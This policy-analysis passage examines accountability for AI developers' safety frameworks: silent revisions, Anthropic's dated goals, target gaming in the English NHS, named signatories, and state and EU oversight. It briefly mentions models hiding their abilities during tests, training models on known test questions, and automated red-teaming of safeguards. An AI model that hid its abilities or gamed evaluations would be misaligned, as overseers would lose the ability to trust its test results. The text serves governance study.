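A precise commitment is of little use if the developer can quietly replace it before anyone checks. California requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, but the justification can give the general direction of the revision without listing what changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this happens.

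Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' safety frameworks, and any explanations the companies published for their revisions. Seven companies had revised their frameworks. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, matching each commitment in the older version to its counterpart in the newer one and looking for new commitments. The resulting dataset has 710 rows, each following one commitment from one version to the next.

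He counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. By this test, he would count a change from "we will" to "we may" but not the renumbering of a section. He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

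A change is "announced" if the reader would know both. It is "partially announced" if the account mentions the commitment or its general category without saying how it changed, and "silent" if the account does not identify it at all. From these counts Zhu calculates two versions of what he calls the silent revision rate:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

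Suppose a developer makes ten material changes to its framework. Its changelog clearly describes four, mentions only the general topic of three, and omits three. The strict rate counts both the topic-only mentions and the omissions, so it is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%. The lenient rate counts only the omissions, so it is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

The real figures were close to these. Eight of the 12 revisions came with some account of what had changed, and together they contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 252 (64%) were silent under the strict test and 118 (30%) under the lenient test.

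| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

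xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu leaves them out of the rates. As a result, a company that explains nothing avoids a bad score. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%.

Some of the changes removed the details that make a commitment checkable. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially from 2020–2024 rates, giving a doubling as an example. Its next version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Microsoft changed how often it would discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to every twelve, which it described in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence". Meta was more open about a bigger change, saying it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release"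 to "Deploy with mitigations".

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share falls to slightly less than half of all material changes. The lower figure is a fairer description of how the frameworks changed overall, although a new commitment may not make up for the loss of a more important old one.

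Weakenings were also harder to spot. Under the strict test, 70% of them were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, but under the lenient test the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore omitted the two kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to mention weakenings only in general terms. Zhu does not claim that they did this deliberately. The people who write a changelog may be more interested in what they added.

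Longer explanations did not reduce the rate of silent changes much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained why the company was giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally. Yet 58 of that revision's 86 material changes were silent under the strict test. One of them removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

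The study's main weakness is its reliance on AI coders. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models did all the reliability checks. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who had also written the rules and settled the disagreements. Two further Claude models recoded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with his codes on which changes were material, but less on how well companies had announced them. Agreement on that question was only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

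Most of the disagreement was about whether to use "announced" or "partially announced". When Zhu re-examined disputed rows, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is more reliable. The results may also be biased in favour of Anthropic, which makes Claude, although Anthropic's combined strict rate of 62% is close to the average.

The results also depend on how finely one divides a framework. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. He had no comparable figures from other industries, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually bad at explaining revisions.

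Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and state its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, would do much of this automatically. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, though not for the large one to version 3.0. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that its redline marked all five material changes. A reader relying only on the company's two written summaries would have missed two of those changes under the strict test.

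A rule that requires only a redline leaves readers to work out which edits matter and whether they weaken a promise. A better rule would also require a short table of material changes, giving the old wording, the new wording and whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment. Developers might respond by making fewer specific promises, since they would have to list each one they later weakened. A duty to list changes would therefore work best alongside a requirement to make specific commitments.

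### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic has tried something like this voluntarily. Since February 2026, its scaling policy has required it to publish a forward-looking Frontier Safety Roadmap and retrospective Risk Reports. The policy describes the Roadmap's contents as public goals that the company will "openly grade" but that are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) gives each goal a target date and includes a dated log of changes. Anthropic moves former goals to an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), which preserves their earlier wording. By October 19, 2026, the company had graded seven goals or parts of goals.

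| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how data-retention rules affect safety | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29 |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Recorded as complete on April 2 |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with likely costs and timelines | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
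| Build a prototype for proving which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for managing AI risks across the industry | July 1, 2026 | Recorded as complete on July 8 |
| Match or beat outside hackers at defeating its safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour follow its published principles | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19 |

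Anthropic counts six of the seven goals as completed, but it did the grading itself and most of the goals were modest. They called for outputs such as a report, a choice of projects or a set of proposals, which a determined company can nearly always deliver. After the data-retention report, Anthropic was supposed to either set a new goal or announce that it would not. It chose not to set one, saying that it had a major project under way and that a dated goal would not help.

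The goal of beating outside hackers was much more informative. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, and it wanted an internal method that was at least as good. It built an automated system and compared it with the best human entries on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison mentions only biological ones. Anthropic said it would publish more detail later, so outsiders still could not verify the result in October.

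The retired goal shows why wording matters. Anthropic had promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are well behaved, which means trying hard to find flaws in those arguments. It later admitted that it had done less of this than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against Claude's principles, which may be sensible, because the checks had found nothing that other reviews missed. Anthropic had never said how much testing would count as thorough, so readers know only what it disclosed, which is that it did less than it planned.

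Anthropic handled one postponement well. Ten days before the May deadline for the secure research environment, it announced a new date and explained that it had moved the staff to more urgent security work. Readers can still see the old date in the archive. This was more transparent than most of the revisions in Zhu's study, but a company has limited reason to worry about missing deadlines it can move.

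Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months and must cover all of its publicly available models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The company must describe the evidence about each model's capabilities, the safeguards and its overall judgement of the risk. It must also discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals it missed. It promises either to keep to the descriptions of safeguards in its reports or to report noteworthy departures from them.

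The policy sets no penalty for missing a goal. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, calls the Roadmap "a detailed list of non-binding safety goals". The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that even what the company calls commitments hardly deserve the name. State law probably does not penalise missed goals either. California requires a developer to comply with its published framework, but that rule may not cover the Roadmap because Anthropic deals with statutory duties in separate compliance documents. Zhu also found that the company had removed three earlier versions of its compliance framework from its website, so readers cannot check the changelog.

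Anthropic's system is still a useful model for a legal duty because it shows that a developer can publish dated safety goals, keep the old versions and admit when it falls short. A statute would need to add tests that developers cannot reinterpret afterwards.

### When people manage the number

Making targets more precise can also make them easier to game. A well-known example comes from the English health service in the early 2000s, when the government expected ambulance services to reach 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Health organisations that failed key targets could receive a public rating of zero stars, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs.

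Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe this as a system that combined targets with "an element of terror". They argue that it depended on assuming that the part of a service the government measured could stand for the whole, and that errors and gaming did not matter.

An eight-minute limit shows how both can fail. An ambulance that arrives after eight minutes and one second counts as a failure, just like one that takes half an hour. A service can improve its score by altering a few times that were just over the limit, or by starting the clock later, without reaching anyone sooner. An analyst can look for this by plotting all the response times. If the times are unaltered, the number of arrivals should change gradually around eight minutes, so a cluster just below the limit and a gap just above it would be suspicious.

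Services can also meet a target honestly and still make the system worse. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that controllers called off one in four dispatched vehicles before they arrived, apparently because sending vehicles early gave them a better chance of meeting the time limit. No target covered patients without an immediate need, and some waited several hours. In general practice, the government wanted every patient to be able to get an appointment within two working days, so many doctors refused to book appointments further ahead, according to *Performance targets*, a summary of this research. The practice met its target, but patients who wanted to book for the following week were worse off.

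In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood mainly conclude that when an organisation reports that it has met a target, neither the government nor the public can tell real success from gaming. This is a strong objection to relying on a developer's own figures. For example, a developer whose experts read 70 of 100 changes to training code would miss the earlier target of reviewing 90%. If staff split those 70 changes into 270 smaller ones, the experts would have read 270 of 300 and met the target exactly, but the same 30 changes would still take effect unread.

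The English evidence also suggests that targets can work. England and Wales had broadly similar funding and goals, but England attached much tougher consequences to failure. By 2002, hospital waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to LSE's *improving public services ambitious targets tough sanctions for failure*. LSE is describing the work of its own professor, Gwyn Bevan, so it has a reason to emphasise his findings. It acknowledges that the tougher system encouraged gaming, so some of the reported improvement may be false, though gaming in England would not easily explain the rise in Welsh waiting times.

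One way to make AI targets harder to game is to use several measures, so that a developer has to manipulate all of them to look good. For example, a developer could report the share of code changes that experts read, the size of the changes that nobody read, and how many planted faults the experts caught. Splitting the reviewed changes into smaller ones would improve only the first figure.

Unannounced checks make false records risky. Suppose a developer claims that experts read 400 changes but has invented 20 of the entries. An inspector who examines 40 entries chosen at random, and can recognise an invented one, has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the developer cannot predict which entries the inspector will examine. The same applies to safety tests, because a developer that knows the exact questions in advance can train its model to pass them.

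Reporting results in ranges reduces the temptation to concentrate on cases near a single limit. An ambulance service could report how many patients waited less than 8 minutes, 8 to 12, 12 to 20, and more than 20. Reaching one patient in just under 8 minutes instead of just over would barely change these figures, and a half-hour wait would still appear in the last group. An AI developer could also report how long it took to suspend a misbehaving model in every case, instead of only the share of cases in which it met a one-hour limit.

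Bevan and Hood's distinction between good and imperfect measures can help in deciding how to respond to a result. They compare good measures, such as waiting times, to dials that readers can take at face value. They compare imperfect ones, such as death rates, to tin openers. These give false alarms and miss real problems, so a bad figure should open an investigation instead of settling the matter. Most current measures of AI safety are imperfect in this way. If a regulator automatically fined developers whenever their monitors caught more misbehaviour, developers would soon report very little of it.

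Targets can also lead managers to hold back if they expect this year's result to become next year's minimum, which researchers call the ratchet effect. A developer that could review 98% of its code changes might stop at 90% to avoid a stricter target. The regulator can weaken this incentive by setting several years of targets in advance, though such targets can go out of date, as two of the UK's carbon budgets did.

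## Naming one person who answers for the report

When a developer misses a target or reports a wrong figure, officials need to know whom to ask for an explanation. In a large company, that can be hard to find out.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose a developer's quarterly summary states that monitors covered every session with an internal model, although one research system ran without monitoring for two months. Several people contributed to this false statement without lying. An engineer had turned the monitoring off to fix a fault and told her manager. An analyst took the figure from a dashboard that left out research systems. A lawyer cut the footnote explaining what the dashboard counted, and a vice president approved the text along with a dozen other documents.

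This is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) saw as an obstacle to holding any single official morally responsible. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the problem. In a responsibility void, no individual is responsible for the outcome. In fragmented responsibility, several people are responsible for different features of it. If the lawyer should have known that the footnote mattered, she is at least partly responsible for the false summary. If everyone acted reasonably on what they knew, the case is a responsibility void.

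Thompson rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. He preferred to judge people, and their excuses, by what they personally caused and chose. This is a serious objection to naming one official, which looks a lot like blaming whoever is at the top.

The objection is much weaker if the law separates the duty to answer from blame. The named official always has to find out what happened and explain it, but faces a penalty only for a personal failure, such as ignoring a warning. A named official is then useful even when nobody deserves punishment. Thompson's later paper, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), observes that the problem of many hands also makes failures harder to investigate and correct. An investigation is easier to start when one person must answer questions.

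### What a named official adds

The official also has a reason to check the report before signing it. Suppose a draft has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, a proper check would catch 80% of such errors, and the official would lose $1 million if a regulator later discovered one. If the regulator discovers 5% of these errors, the check saves the official $4,000 on average, which may be less than the cost of the executive time it takes. If the regulator discovers 50%, the check saves $40,000 on average. Pride and reputation matter too, but requiring a signature does much less to encourage checking when the signatory expects nobody to examine the report.

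To be more than someone to blame, the person named also needs the authority to hold back a misleading report, a budget for checking it, access to the underlying records and staff, and protection from dismissal for reporting bad news.

### Certifying company accounts

The best-known signature requirement comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have read each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that it fairly presents the company's finances.

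The officers must also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to bring accurate information to them. They state that they have evaluated these controls and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Otherwise, officers could certify only what they knew and protect themselves by knowing as little as possible.

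An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to $1 million in fines and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the certification was wilful. But it is hard to prove that an officer knew a report was false. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the healthcare company HealthSouth, with certifying false accounts. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

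### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

The UK's Senior Managers Regime relies less on proving what an executive knew. It began with banks in March 2016, after regulators had been unable to hold individuals responsible for many failures in the financial crisis. It later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management post. It must submit a statement of that person's responsibilities and keep a map showing how all the senior managers' responsibilities fit together. If something goes wrong, the regulator can look up who was responsible at the time, even if that person has since left.

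To penalise a senior manager for a firm's failure, the regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the plan before the regime began. The test is close to Thompson's idea of personal responsibility, because holding the post is not enough to justify a penalty. Regulators can also penalise managers for breaking rules about their own conduct.

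The regime has produced few published penalties. Three of the best-known decisions concern two men.

| Year | Senior manager | Penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | £642,430 | Tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower |
| 2023 | Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB | £81,620 | Failed to make sure that TSB properly supervised a supplier before moving customers to a new computer system |
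| 2025 | Jes Staley, by then a former chief executive | About £1.1 million and a ban from senior posts, after an appeal | Approved a misleading letter from Barclays to a regulator |

The letter is the closest parallel to an AI safety report, since a company made a misleading statement to a regulator and the executive who approved it was personally penalized. But the letter was about Staley's own relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, so he could easily tell whether it was accurate. Abarca's position was more like that of an AI executive, who has to rely on engineers and outside testers for assurance that a system is ready.

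Few penalties could mean that managers behave well because they fear the regime, or that regulators can rarely prove a case, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services has its own version, which is relevant because the department also houses DIGIT, the state's new AI office. Banks, insurers and other companies under its cybersecurity rules must report on the previous year by April 15. Since 2024, they have had to file either a certification that they materially complied with the rules or an acknowledgment that they did not, which must identify the requirements they failed to meet and give a timetable for fixing the failures.

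The company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign, so that the signatories include someone who controls the money and someone who understands the systems. The company must also keep the records supporting its answer for five years, so an inspector can later ask what the signatories relied on.

A company can be fined heavily for a false certificate. In 2021, under an earlier version of the rules, the department fined the broker National Securities Corporation itself $3 million. The company had certified compliance without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires users to provide a second proof of identity besides a password.

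Years of certificates signed by two people at the top of each company have not ensured that somebody takes charge of each risk, and the problem of many hands can persist lower down. Mondaq describes guidance on yearly cybersecurity risk assessments that the department published in September 2026. The department listed "failing to assign ownership" among the common gaps its examiners had found, and said that such gaps had contributed to deficient security programmes.

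### Goal leaders in federal agencies

The Results Act is milder. Each priority goal has a named official, called the goal leader, who must explain progress at quarterly meetings but signs no certificate and faces no legal penalty for missing the goal. Goal leaders therefore have less reason to hide bad results, but they may also have less reason to care about them. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office found that many goal leaders' own performance plans were not clearly connected to their goals, and recommended that agencies fix this.

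This model suits targets better than statements of fact. A safety executive who sets an ambitious target and narrowly misses it should have to explain why, but fining them personally would lead other executives to set easy targets. A false statement about how many code changes experts reviewed is different, because the company controls whether it reports the number honestly.

### Whether signing changes conduct

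Requiring executives to sign reports is popular, but the evidence that signing changes their behaviour is limited. Some of the earliest evidence comes from June 2002, when the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices barely responded, whether or not executives certified on time, apparently because investors had already decided whose accounts to trust.

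*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that share prices did rise in response to certification at the 42 banking groups covered by the order. One explanation is that outsiders find banks' accounts especially hard to judge. If so, a signature might matter more on an AI developer's report, since outsiders know even less about how the company uses its models. But both studies measured what investors believed, and a signature can reassure people without making the report more accurate.

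*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies did less to raise their reported profits through accounting choices and more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Managers may have become more careful about what they signed while finding other ways to reach the same profit figures. The study cannot isolate the effect of signing, because Congress introduced certification along with new rules for auditors, and accounting scandals had already put companies under scrutiny.

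An AI developer could respond similarly by signing a true figure for expert review of code changes while letting staff split the reviewed changes into smaller ones.

Moving the signature from the bottom of a form to the top does not appear to make people fill it in more honestly. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in 2012 that it did, and some government agencies changed their forms. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, then found no effect in five similar experiments with 4,559 people or in a direct repeat of one of the original experiments with 1,235. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that somebody had fabricated data in its field experiment. These studies compared only the position of a signature, so they do not show that signing is useless, but they do show that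 redesigning a form is no substitute for checking what people write on it.

In a 2020 Bank of England evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the Senior Managers Regime had improved individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, which had championed the regime, so they had little reason to criticise it.

Together, these studies give little reason to expect a signature alone to make a dishonest company honest. The practical argument for naming an official is stronger, because the regulator then has someone to question and the company's staff have someone who must listen to them.

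### What AI laws require of companies

None of the three state laws requires a senior executive to sign a safety report. California came close in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The April version of California Legislature's *SB1047* (2024) would have required developers to file yearly certification reports signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It would also have required a new state division to publish summaries of its findings.

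California's SB 53 has no equivalent rule, so a developer does not have to name anyone. Its safety framework must cover ten topics, including "internal governance practices to ensure implementation", but the developer can describe a committee, a sequence of approvals or a single executive.

The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to the National Law Review. The rewritten text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaces that firmer rule with California's phrase about internal governance.

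A developer must name a main contact in its disclosure statement, but that person only has to receive the state's inquiries and doesn't have to answer for the report. A junior lawyer with no access to the safety team could do the job by forwarding emails. If the developer breaks the law, the Attorney General can seek a penalty only from the company, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

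From 2028, Illinois will require each developer's independent auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) interprets this as carrying out the safety framework, and notes that the Act does not otherwise define the "internal controls" the auditor must examine. The word "empowerment" is the valuable part because it lets an auditor criticise a company that gave someone the title without the staff or authority to do the job. But the Act does not plainly order the company to designate anyone, and only the lead auditor signs the audit report.

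Illinois also copied California's rule that officers and directors must hear about employees' safety concerns every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine says they receive summaries, but the Illinois General Assembly wrote that the company must share "the disclosures and responses" themselves. A manager who sent them a reassuring summary in place of an alarming disclosure would therefore probably break the law. But the material goes to the officers and directors as a group, so each can assume that another will act.

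The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) is much more specific. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A company can arrange them differently, but regulators will presume that it meets this commitment if it follows the arrangement below in a way that suits its risks.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council | Separate from the executives who run the company |
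| Owning the risk, including the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of the risky work, such as the head of research | They assign parts of the job to managers below them |
| Supporting and monitoring this work | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer | Must not also run research or product development |
| Giving assurance that the system is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar official | Internal auditors help, with outside assurance where appropriate |

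The rule about the monitoring executive addresses a conflict of interest that a signature alone would not remove. A head of research who also checks the safety of research has to report on decisions he or she wanted to make. Smaller companies have more freedom to combine the two jobs because they may not have enough executives to separate them.

The Code also covers most of what a responsible official needs. Signatories must provide staff, money, access to information and computing power appropriate to the risk. Computing power matters because a safety executive who has to ask the research department for it may be unable to run a test before the release date. The Code offers weaker protection for people who report risks to the authorities. It lists not retaliating against them as an example of a healthy risk culture, which reads more like an indicator than a firm promise.

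Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the same text, requires companies to describe in their safety frameworks how they divide responsibilities, so the AI Office can see which posts carry which duties. However, the Code does not require one person to sign the Model Report, and with four kinds of responsibility, people could still argue about who was responsible for an incident. The White House Accord's board committee would not settle this either, because responsibility would still rest with a group. A company could avoid the dispute by naming the executive who owns the risk as the person who answers to the AI Office.

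### Who answers for the government

Governor Hochul chose Marc Gilman in September 2026 to run New York's AI compliance office, according to *Gov. Hochul Says New York's New AI Compliance Office Could Explore 'Kill Switch'* (Justin, 2026). Gilman was already a lawyer at the Department of Financial Services and had been general counsel at a software company.

Under the RAISE Act, his office reports to the Superintendent of Financial Services. From January 1, 2028, it must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals for critical safety incidents, relevant safety information and any changes it recommends to the Act. The New York State Senate listed the recipients as the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the leading members from each party on two technology committees. The Act does not require the office to publish the report.

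Including the minority party is a sensible precaution because its members have more reason to ask a governor's appointee awkward questions. But the duty belongs to the office, not to Gilman personally, and the Act does not require him to testify about the report or require anyone to respond to it. Illinois similarly requires its emergency agency to report to the General Assembly and the governor by January 1, 2029, and every year after.

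Chief AI officers at federal agencies deal with the government's own use of AI and have no authority over developers. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to appoint or keep one. Each officer coordinates the agency's use of AI and can waive some safeguards for high-impact uses, such as decisions about benefits, but must track the waivers and report them to OMB. The officers must also promote AI adoption, so they combine two roles that the European Code tries to keep apart. Their reports go mainly to another part of the same administration, although agencies also publish some of the material.

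A more senior federal post appeared in October 2026, when President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). The appointment does not itself create a duty to report, and unless Congress or the president sets one, Clayton answers for this work only to the president. Members of Congress could ask about it when he presents the intelligence agencies' yearly threat assessment, but that report is part of his job as Director of National Intelligence.

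### Scapegoats, paperwork and technical claims

Critics of named officials worry that a company will appoint someone expendable. The TSB case partly supports this worry. The bank paid £48.65 million for the failure. Abarca was the only individual regulators fined, even though other executives and the board had been involved in the decision to go ahead. A law can reduce the danger by requiring the named person to be an executive with power over releases and budgets, and by keeping the company liable as well. It can also require the company to record any request for staff or access that it refused. An official who asked for more testers and was refused would then have a good defence, and the regulator would know whom to question next.

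A second danger is defensive paperwork. Chief executives who must certify their accounts often ask the managers below them to sign similar certificates, and those managers may ask their own staff. This can be useful if people check their part before signing, but it can also produce hundreds of signatures from people who each assume somebody else did the checking, which recreates the problem of many hands. In the UK, the burden became large enough that in 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's administrative cost. A short certificate about a few important facts would be less likely to lead to defensive paperwork than one covering the whole report.

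The most difficult objection is that the signatory may not understand the report. A finance chief cannot check every transaction either, but accountants have settled methods for turning transactions into accounts. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how to show that a model is not hiding its abilities during a test. An executive who certifies that "catastrophic risk is low" may present an uncertain judgement as a confident one, and readers may trust it more than the scientists who made it do.

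The executive could instead certify what he or she can reasonably establish. For a quarterly internal-use summary, the executive might certify that the figures came from the named records, that the safety team saw the final text, that nobody refused the team access to relevant systems, and that the summary mentions any serious disagreement about the conclusions. A technical leader could sign separately for the choice of tests and their limits. The form should also let the company admit that it cannot make one of these statements and explain why, as New York's cybersecurity rules do, so that an executive with doubts doesn't have to choose between signing anyway and missing the deadline.

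New York may be able to try this without a new statute, because DIGIT can decide what the disclosure statement must contain and can consider further reporting requirements. The office could ask each developer to name the executive who answers for its quarterly summaries, then propose a rule requiring that person's signature. A developer might object that the legislature deliberately removed the duty to designate senior personnel, so DIGIT could more easily defend asking for a name than imposing penalties on the person named.

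## Who checks the reports and what follows from them

An executive has more reason to check a report before signing it if someone else may check it later. Whether that later check happens depends mostly on what the office receiving the report can demand and whether it has staff who understand the answers.

### What happens after a filing arrives

The three states and the European Union send confidential filings to very different offices.

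| Place | Who receives the filings | How that office can learn more | Who can seek or impose a penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | By asking, with no express power in SB 53 to compel an answer | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | By making rules that add to the reports | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
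| Illinois | Emergency management agency | From 2028, by reading a yearly auditor's report | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | AI Office | By demanding documents and evaluating the model itself | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's Office of Emergency Services mostly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may read the internal-use summaries. If one of them sees that a developer monitored fewer of its models' sessions this quarter, she can write to the company to ask why, but the California Legislature did not give her office express power to compel a reply, inspect records or test a model.

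A similar problem arises when a large frontier developer fails to send a summary. The developer can face a penalty, but only the Attorney General can sue for it, and SB 53 does not require the office to tell him that a summary is late. An official has to notice that it is missing, decide to refer the matter, and persuade another department to sue.

SB 53 also contained no appropriation, so the money for reading these filings has to come from the ordinary state budget. The office does seem to have hired some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report on implementing the law (Ziosi et al.), now works there.

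Another gap is that SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but the Attorney General would have to rely on some other law to punish it for failing to do so.

The state may learn more from employees than from filings. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. They can do this before anyone is hurt, whereas companies must report most kinds of incident only after harm has occurred. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This protection also matters for periodic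 reports, because an engineer who turned off monitoring is much more likely than a state official to notice that a summary is wrong.

New York put its office, DIGIT, inside a financial regulator, which has long experience of examining companies' records, and charges developers for the cost. If developers send uninformative summaries, DIGIT can use its rule-making power to specify what the next ones must contain. California's office has no comparable general power over the contents of summaries. But DIGIT depends on the Attorney General to seek the penalty if a developer files a false safety report.

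The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents, evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider that refuses or supplies misleading information. These powers took effect in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them. In 2025, the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but only some of them supervise general-purpose models, because the office also promotes AI research and adoption.

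### The Illinois audit, step by step

Of the three states, only Illinois requires someone outside the company to check its compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) outlines how the process works.

1. The developer hires an independent third party with demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
2. The auditor examines whether the developer met its obligations under the Act and assesses the internal controls that are supposed to ensure this. The work must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
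3. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied". If it did not, the auditor explains each deviation and recommends improvements.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General.
5. The developer keeps the audit report for the life of the model plus five years.

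The second step will require access to material the public cannot see. Suppose a developer's framework promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, and the published version leaves out the testers' names and methods. An auditor who reads only that version cannot tell whether the tests took place. She needs the full framework, the contract with the testers, their results, and the date the company approved the release.

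Even with that access, the auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. A company with a vague framework would probably pass, while a company that missed one test required by a demanding framework would have to explain the deviation in public. The audit therefore adds to the existing incentive to write vague commitments, unless Illinois also specifies how detailed a framework must be.

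Another weakness is that developers hire their own auditors, so auditors who want their contracts renewed have a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Barring auditors from owning shares in their clients would not remove this pressure.

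The regulators also receive only the redacted copy. Redaction is reasonable in a public document, since describing a weakness in a company's security could help someone exploit it. But the emergency agency and the Attorney General are the bodies most able to act on that information. They would have to ask the developer for the full report, which it is supposed to keep partly for such requests.

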